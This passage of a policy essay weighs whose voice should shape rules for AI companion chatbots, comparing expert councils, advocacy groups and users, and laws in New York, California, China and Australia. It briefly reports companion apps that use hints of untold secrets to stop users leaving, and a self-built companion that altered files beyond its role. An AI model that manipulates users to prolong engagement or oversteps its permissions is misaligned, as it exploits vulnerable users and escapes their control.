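OpenAI's current list omits Johansen and Przybylski without explanation. By August 2026 Johansen was the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). She may have more influence in that job than she had as an adviser, but she is no longer independent of the company.

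### What experts know and what they stand to gain

"Expert" covers several kinds of work, and being good at one gives little authority in another.

| Group | What they usually know best | What their training can't settle | Interests they may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Whether a patient is ill or in danger, and what may help | How common harm is among people who never seek treatment | Chatbots may compete with their services |
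| Computer scientists | How a model behaves and how to test it | Whether a behavior makes users' lives worse | Grants, data and jobs from AI companies |
| Ethicists | What an argument assumes and whether it is consistent | How often companions help or harm | A reputation built on one position |
| Campaigners | How companies respond to pressure, and what families report to them | Whether those families' cases are typical | Donations and publicity, which alarm can increase |

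Professional interests can give experts reasons both to criticize AI tools and to go easy on the companies that make them. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, says AI tools work best alongside a licensed human professional. That arrangement would protect the jobs of the association's members, though he may also be right. In the association's 2026 survey, only 24% of psychologists thought patients would one day prefer therapy chatbots, so most don't seem to expect to lose patients to them. The association also works with OpenAI on young people's mental health, and if it wants to influence the company, it has some reason to stay on good terms with it. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) describes an October 2026 OpenAI panel where Evans and Cerioli spoke and the company's chief of global affairs moderated.

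Academic researchers often depend on companies too. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent studies. Research on social media shows that ties to companies can go undisclosed. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in seven leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journal's rules required them to disclose, but fewer than half of those papers disclosed it.

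Their definition of a tie was broad. It included having recently written a paper with a Google employee, even if the new paper had nothing to do with Google. A tie also doesn't make a finding wrong. The choice of topics is more worrying. Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms themselves work. If companion research followed the same pattern, there would be many studies of lonely users and few of how apps respond when users say goodbye.

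Critics also take companies' money. In May 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) launched a Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products, with funding from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and others. The institute claims full editorial independence and bars its funders' current employees from its advisory board. Four months earlier, Common Sense Media had joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure that, among other things, would protect children from emotional dependency on AI and simulated romance with it.

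Even after that, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk in October, Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The money evidently did not buy a good rating, although it could still affect choices that outsiders can't see, such as which products to test first.

### People who are both

The therapist in Eom and colleagues' study also used AI companions, and said losing one in a model change felt like having it "ripped out of my arms". A support group called this person "double-crazy". Elizabeth Barnes writes about disability as both a philosopher and a disabled person. Ursula Whiteside, a suicide-prevention researcher whom Psychiatric Times (2025) interviewed about chatbots, has had suicidal thoughts herself.

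Such people can notice when a clinical term fits an experience badly, or when a user's explanation overlooks something clinicians see often. A seat for someone like Whiteside would have answered the main complaint about OpenAI's council and added personal experience of a crisis. But one person can't represent both groups. A therapist who loves an AI companion finds it as hard as any other user to judge what a year without it would have been like. A company could also easily appoint one such person and claim to have heard everybody.

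### Choosing the voice that agrees

On the day OpenAI announced its council, Altman wrote that the company would relax some limits because they had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (quoted in Dataconomy). Within a few hours, OpenAI had cited experts as evidence of its caution and users as a reason to relax its limits. Either decision may have been right, but OpenAI will learn little from consulting experts and users if it can always cite whichever group agrees with it.

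Companies can also influence what users appear to think. Two of Eom and colleagues' participants said that app developers had confronted people who posted complaints in user forums, and one of them said the developers deleted negative posts and blocked the people who wrote them. If so, a company that cites its forum as evidence of user satisfaction is partly citing the results of its own moderation.

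OpenAI could make this harder for itself by announcing in advance whose advice it will seek on which question and publishing that advice whether or not it agrees. For example, it could have published the council's objection to adult mode in January instead of leaving the public to learn of it from a newspaper.

### Four tests of standing

People with a personal stake in a rule have a claim to be heard because they will be harmed if the rule is wrong. Members of the #keep4o movement have such a stake, and so do Adam Raine's parents, who have already lost their son. But a stake can also bias people, and an adviser can do the job without one, just as a heart surgeon doesn't need to have had a heart attack. The members of OpenAI's council may never have used an AI companion, but that alone is not a good reason to exclude them.

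People count as experts only on the questions their knowledge covers. GPT-4o's supporters can describe how a sudden change of model affects their day, but they can't tell whether the model raised the risk of suicide. Adam's parents know what he wrote and what his family failed to see. They don't know how often other conversations go the same way. The council could assess research on emotional dependence, but its members had no special knowledge of how much of that risk an adult should be free to take.

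People need no mandate to speak for themselves, but anyone who claims to speak for others should be accountable to them. Otherwise the most confident member of a group can pass off their own opinion as everyone's. The UN disability committee uses a similar idea when it distinguishes organizations *of* disabled people from organizations *for* them. Most prominent voices do badly on this test. Users can't vote out a hashtag's spokespeople, OpenAI picks its own council, and teenagers have no formal control over Common Sense Media. Adam's parents can't ask him what he would have wanted, but they can speak as his parents without claiming to represent other families.

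Disclosure lets listeners decide how much to discount what they hear, and it takes so little effort that every participant should have to provide it. Duchesne and Xu disclosed that they belonged to the movement they were surveying. The Youth AI Safety Institute says on its website that some of its funders make products it tests. When OpenAI announced its council, it didn't say whether the members are paid.

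These tests should be stricter for groups that would get more power. A stake or relevant knowledge should be enough for a hearing, but a group that can block a rule on other people's behalf should also be accountable to them. The #keep4o movement could advise OpenAI now on how much notice users need before it retires a model. If heavy users got the power to delay a restriction for six months, they should first be able to elect the people who would use that power.

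## Must one rule bind every user?

People argue most fiercely over whose advice to follow when one rule has to fit everybody. If a company can tell a 14-year-old boy from a 40-year-old woman using the same chatbot, it could refuse him a romantic partner and still offer her one. Different rules for different users could protect the people critics worry about most and leave other users the features they value. Such rules also have drawbacks, some of which affect people who never wanted a companion.

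### Six instruments, from mildest to strictest

A rule-maker who worries about a companion feature has several options short of banning it.

| Instrument | What it costs users | What would justify it | Whose judgment matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Almost nothing | The information is true and could change someone's mind | Researchers who test whether people understand it |
| Reminders | A moment's attention | People lose track of time | Users and researchers |
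| Changed default | They have to ask for the feature | Most people with no strong view would want it off | The general public |
| Opt-in with an age check | Adults give up time and some privacy | Serious risk to children, and a check that works | Child-safety experts on the risk, adult users on the burden |
| Limits for minors | Minors lose the feature | Evidence of risk at that age | Developmental researchers, parents and teenagers |
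| Prohibition for all | Everyone loses the feature | Serious harm that milder measures can't prevent | Researchers on the harm, users on the loss |

Disclosure helps only people who don't already know what is being disclosed. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. The women understood the software well, yet still experienced the companion as someone who made its own choices. They would learn nothing new from a notice that the chatbot is not human. An app's customers might find it more useful to know that the app hints at untold secrets to keep them talking longer when they try to say goodbye.

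Users can dismiss a reminder or switch a default back, and OpenAI's user-level rules are defaults of this kind. Its shelved adult mode would have required users to opt in and pass an age check. The root-level rule "Respect real-world ties" is a prohibition that applies to everyone, but only on OpenAI's models.

Limits for minors are easier to justify than limits for adults, because nearly everyone accepts that parents and governments may restrict a child's choices. People still disagree about which limits are sensible, and teenagers know best what they would lose. A ban for everyone is the hardest to defend, because it also overrides adults' choices.

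### California, New York and Australia

American states began with the mildest rules. WSKG (2025) reported that New York's 2025 budget included a law requiring companies to refer suicidal users to crisis hotlines and to tell users that their AI companions are not human. Companies must repeat that notice at least every three hours during a long conversation.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on October 13, 2025. The law closely follows New York's, according to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026). Companies must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must publish how they respond to suicidal users. The three-hour reminder applies only to users the company knows are minors, and companies must take steps to keep sexually explicit images from them. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer,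 campaigned for the bill. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, partly because he feared it would end up barring minors from such products altogether.

In September 2026 Newsom signed another law, which leaves more of the details to the companies. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that developers must assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

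New York went much further on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors from January 1, 2027. Four of them, including promoting self-harm and encouraging a child to keep chats secret, have few defenders. The other eight mostly concern companionship. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is a living character, imply a personal or professional relationship with them, flatter them or ask unprompted about their emotions.

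The chatbot also may not use personal or health information that comes from an earlier session or is more than twelve hours old. Read literally, the rules would require a fifteen-year-old with diabetes to mention it again every time she asked for a recipe, and would prevent a drama student from asking the chatbot to play Juliet.

The law also affects adults, because a company may offer them these features only after using an approved method to establish that they are not minors. Until then, everyone in New York gets the restricted version. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which objected to an earlier draft, called its definition of a chatbot "far too broad". The final text keeps most of that wording, so it covers companion apps and almost any other chatbot that can discuss more than one narrow subject. Someone who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets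 and diet plans may have to pass an age check before it can remember an allergy.

Officials and campaigners had the most visible influence on the New York law. Sacha Haworth, who runs The Tech Oversight Project (2026), said the law was written by lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". She did not mention young users. More than 300 New York mental health practitioners and over 20 organizations endorsed the bill. In a New York State Senate announcement, James Steyer of Common Sense Media supported it by saying that three in four teenagers use AI companions. That overstates his organization's survey, which counted teenagers who had tried one even once.

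Australia gave the industry a larger role. Industry associations drafted the country's online safety code and consulted the public, and the eSafety Commissioner then registered it. Fraser and colleagues think the code is strong on what they call "locks and blocks", such as age checks and filters, and on holding companies accountable. They find it weaker on unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. A further Australian proposal, from October 2026, concerns chatbots that create emotional intimacy.

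Fraser and colleagues would add a general duty of care, under which companies would have to look after their users even where no specific rule applied. Such a duty could require companies to treat a widower and a suicidal student differently, without legislators having to foresee either case. But a company that can't tell what a broad duty requires may decide it is safer to offer no companions.

### China's Interim Measures

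China's rules apply nationwide and use most of the instruments in the table. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on April 10, 2026, effective July 15. The Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover services that imitate a human personality to offer the public sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work and study tools that don't offer such interaction.

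Several duties apply whatever the user's age:

- Companies must make clear that users are talking to an AI, and remind them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- If a user shows signs of dependence, the company must add prominent warnings, such as pop-ups.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not try to continue the conversation. This would rule out the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps.
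- If a user is clearly in mortal danger, the company must step in and tell the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The last duty is a good deal more intrusive than OpenAI's trusted-contact feature, which adults can choose not to use.

The Measures ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors but not for adults. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other kind of companion, and companies must offer a mode for minors that lets parents limit time and spending. Companies also may not indulge users of any age so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. This rule resembles OpenAI's on real-world ties, and it likewise leaves unclear whether a companion may offer exclusive devotion to an adult who asks for it.

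Some of the Measures have nothing to do with users' welfare, such as the ban on companions producing content that endangers the state or goes against "core socialist values". Concern for lonely people can't justify those parts, and someone could reject them while supporting the two-hour reminder.

China's government published a draft on December 27, 2025, and took comments until January 25, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft would have stopped companies from simulating the relatives of older users. The final text drops this ban, so an old man may talk to an imitation of his dead wife. It asks companies to warn older people about risks and answer their requests for help, and it encourages companionship services for them. The consultation may have caused the change, though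 the dates alone don't prove it. China has ratified the UN disability convention, so it had a duty to consult organizations of disabled people about rules that affect them.

Chinese commentary on the Measures comes largely from professionals. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes a law school dean and a standards official but no users. The dean expects companies to stop chasing excessive engagement, and the official wants more detailed rules.

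In a Chinese comparison of the two countries, *价值嵌入与程序防御* (roughly, "Embedded values and procedural defense"), 辛 (2026) argues that American law lets users decide how close to get to an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. In this account, China regards users as vulnerable and tries to protect them within their families and society. The contrast fits the American laws of 2025 but fits New York's new law poorly. For teenagers, New York forbids flattery and most memory of personal matters, neither of which China bans outright.

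### What the companies withdrew

The Measures let adults have AI partners, but three large companies withdrew user-made companions from everyone. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' notices and news reports from the weeks around July 15.

| Service | Companions | Arrangements for users |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Feature ended June 30 | Copy or screenshot chats beforehand |
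| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Ended by July 15 | Copy or export chats beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Ended July 15 | View and save records until October 15 |
| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Continued | Blocks in minor mode; two-hour reminders |
| Xingye | Continued | Minor mode with fewer characters, closed from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Zhumengdao | Continued | Announced more protection for minors and clearer AI labels |

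These are reported measures, and nobody audited whether each company applied them to everyone.

The timing suggests that the law was connected to the withdrawals, but Yuan and colleagues stress that it does not show the law caused any of them. ByteDance closed the companions in Doubao but kept those in Maoxiang, and some users took this as proof that the law had not required the closure. Others replied that Maoxiang was built for role-play and had different safeguards. Some users suspected that the companies wanted to move people to paid products or concentrate on business customers.

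Cost is another possible explanation. A company that depends on companions for its revenue has to distinguish adults from minors and healthy attachment from dependence. A company that sells a general assistant can drop the companion feature and lose little. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), but the authorities can also order a company to stop a service. If this reasoning is right, a law that treats adults and minors differently can still leave many adults without AI companions, because no company has to offer what the law permits.

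### What users on RedNote would have accepted

Yuan and colleagues also studied how people reacted on RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social media platform. They searched for posts published between April 10 and August 10, 2026, and used a language model to pick out 1,556 that seemed relevant. From these they drew a varied sample of 120 and analyzed the 89 that were still online when they collected the discussions, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They published paraphrases instead of quotations to protect people's privacy.

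Many of the users accepted some regulation. One wrote that identity checks or a reasonable fee would have been fine if established relationships could continue. Others supported stronger protection for minors, time reminders and limits on particular functions. These are roughly the middle instruments in the table, and the Measures already included several of them.

Users called the withdrawals "one-size-fits-all" because companies seemed to treat adults like children, and people who had had a companion for three years like people who had tried one for an evening. They also objected that losing a companion could leave people with little other support worse off. One user said that protective measures should not simply take away access or choice. The complaint applies more to what several companies did than to the law, which calls for different levels of supervision and bans AI partners only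 for minors.

Users proposed two kinds of alternatives. One kind would have kept companions available, for example by letting adults choose a companion's role while restricting minors. The other concerned how companies should restrict or close a service. Users wanted longer notice, explanations, a way to appeal, complete copies of their records, a period of read-only access and help moving elsewhere.

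The study can't show how common these views were. People who were indifferent to the withdrawals, or relieved by them, had less reason to post, and some commenters may never have had a companion. Of the 34 sampled posts from after the shutdown, 14 had disappeared, for unknown reasons, before the researchers collected the discussions. People in China may also be careful about criticizing a government measure in public. Still, the posts make it hard to claim that attached users reject every limit.

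### What age checks cost adults

An adult has to give up some privacy to prove she is over 18. If she uploads a passport to an app where she talks to an AI husband, a leak could reveal both her name and the relationship. New York's law tries to reduce this risk. Companies may use the information only to determine age and must normally delete it at once. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous. A face scan would qualify because it needs no government identification, but a person who fears exposure may dislike it just as much.

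Companies can also estimate age from how someone uses the product, as OpenAI does. Many adults would never notice such a check, but it can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. OpenAI's system let many minors pass as adults. If a similar system took 2% of adults for minors, it would wrongly restrict 14 million of the roughly 700 million adults who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. A stricter system would catch more minors but also restrict more adults, so someone has to decide how many wrongly restricted adults are acceptable for each additional minor caught. Yuan and colleagues mention users in China who were put in minor mode without an explanation.

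Age is also a crude measure of who needs protection. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (roughly, "Precision regulation of anthropomorphic AI services"; 董 and 汪, 2026) criticizes the Measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups, and proposes adding a person's mental state. That would bring the law closer to the cases clinicians describe. But companies would then have to judge their customers' mental health, and people with a diagnosis could lose features that everyone else keeps. The UN disability committee objects to such tests. A safer version would let people state their own needs in advance.

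### Who would opt in

An opt-in for companion features could attract the people those features put at risk. Replika's heavy users reportedly tended to be struggling, and lonelier people seem to turn to chatbots more. Nobody has yet shown that opt-ins have this effect, but it is plausible enough to plan for.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an affectionate companion would seriously harm 200 of 10,000 adults. If half of those 200 opted in, along with a tenth of everyone else, the feature would have 1,080 users, and 100 of them (about 9%) would be at risk. That share is much higher than the 2% in the whole group, and a critic could fairly call the users a vulnerable population. Yet the opt-in would expose only half as many vulnerable people as a feature that was on for everyone. A prohibition would expose none of them, but it would take the feature from 980 people it would not seriously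 harm.

One advantage of this concentration is that the company knows which users to check on, and it could check on those 1,080 more carefully than 10,000. It could ask them every few months whether they still want the feature, and let them lock it off for a fixed period, as casinos let gamblers exclude themselves. A lock would suit people who want to stop and can't, without overriding anyone, because users would set it themselves.

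### Companions that people build themselves

People who can't get the companion they want from a company may make their own. After the Chinese withdrawals, some RedNote users tried to rebuild their companions by connecting to a model directly or running one on their own hardware. Others shared tools and instructions. Not everyone could follow this advice, and one person replied that they did not own a computer.

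Feng and colleagues describe what such companions are like, but they don't show that strict rules lead people to build them. All ten women they interviewed had sustained a relationship with their companion, and nine called it a romantic partner. Six had never programmed before. They had added features such as long-term memory and timers that let the model act while the user is away.

The builders also had to set the limits that a company would normally set. One let her companion order takeout but insisted on confirming the payment. Another's companion altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, so she restricted it to reading files. A third deleted a large part of her instructions to the model because the companion said they were too controlling. In published code for companions, Feng and colleagues found one program that pauses contact after a goodbye and another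 that messages the user's phone unless the model explicitly decides not to.

Most laws would probably not cover these arrangements. China's Measures apply to services for the public, and New York regulates whoever provides a companion to a user. A root-level rule still applies when someone builds a companion on OpenAI's models, but not when they run another company's model at home. A prohibition could therefore move some determined users to companions that offer no reminders or crisis referrals and have no clinicians involved.

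This is a drawback of strict rules, but nobody knows how large it is. Building a companion takes time, money and patience, and most people who lose one may stop or switch to another app. A critic can accept that a few people will get around a rule and still think it protects many more. Feng and colleagues suggest making the building blocks safer, for example by including a read-only mode and storing a user's refusal as a fixed setting instead of an instruction the model might ignore. That would help whether or not the rules for companies become stricter.

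### Notice, export and appeal

A company that removes a companionship feature still has a duty to give users notice, hand over their records and hear their appeals, whether or not the feature's critics were right about companionship. Even a critic who thinks AI partners are harmful has no reason to want them to vanish overnight, since a sudden loss can hurt the vulnerable people the critic worries about.

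China's Measures include all three. A company that closes a companion service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, announce the closure promptly. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat histories. Companies must provide an accessible complaints channel with deadlines for replies, and a way for people they identify as minors to complain. But the Measures set no minimum notice period or standard format for chat histories.

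News reports of Doubao's closure had appeared by July 4, eleven days before it took effect and fewer than the fifteen days GPT-4o's users got. Doubao let people view and save their records for another three months, but according to Qianwen's notices, access to records would end with the service. Doubao's notice had suggested exporting conversations as text, but one RedNote user reported that it had no way to export them. Another user could not find any way to contact a company about a refund.

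Records are worth having even though they don't bring a companion back. Some users who moved their companion to another service said it still remembered their past and talked naturally. Others found that it invented shared memories or had lost its warmth. One said, in the researchers' paraphrase, that the change "felt like losing my lover for a second time". Users need time to compare the new version with the original while both are available, so records that arrive on the last day are much less useful.

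Yuan and colleagues recommend that companies say exactly what will end, when, and whether it might return. They also want companies to distinguish what the law requires from what they have chosen to do. If Doubao had done this, its users would have known whether to complain to ByteDance or the government. Records should come in a form people can read, with a note of anything missing.

A danger, such as a companion that starts encouraging users to hurt themselves, can justify shorter notice. It rarely justifies withholding the records. Some people will use them to rebuild the companion outside any safeguards, but others will keep them as people keep old letters.

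New York's new law has no provisions on notice or records. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse points out that companies have little time to prepare before January 1. Teenagers may have less, because the law does not require anyone to warn them that a companion they have talked to for a year will no longer be able to use what they told it. The law also gives adults no right to appeal if an age check mistakes them for minors. The attorney general can write further rules to carry out the law, and these could require a person to review such cases and reply within a week.
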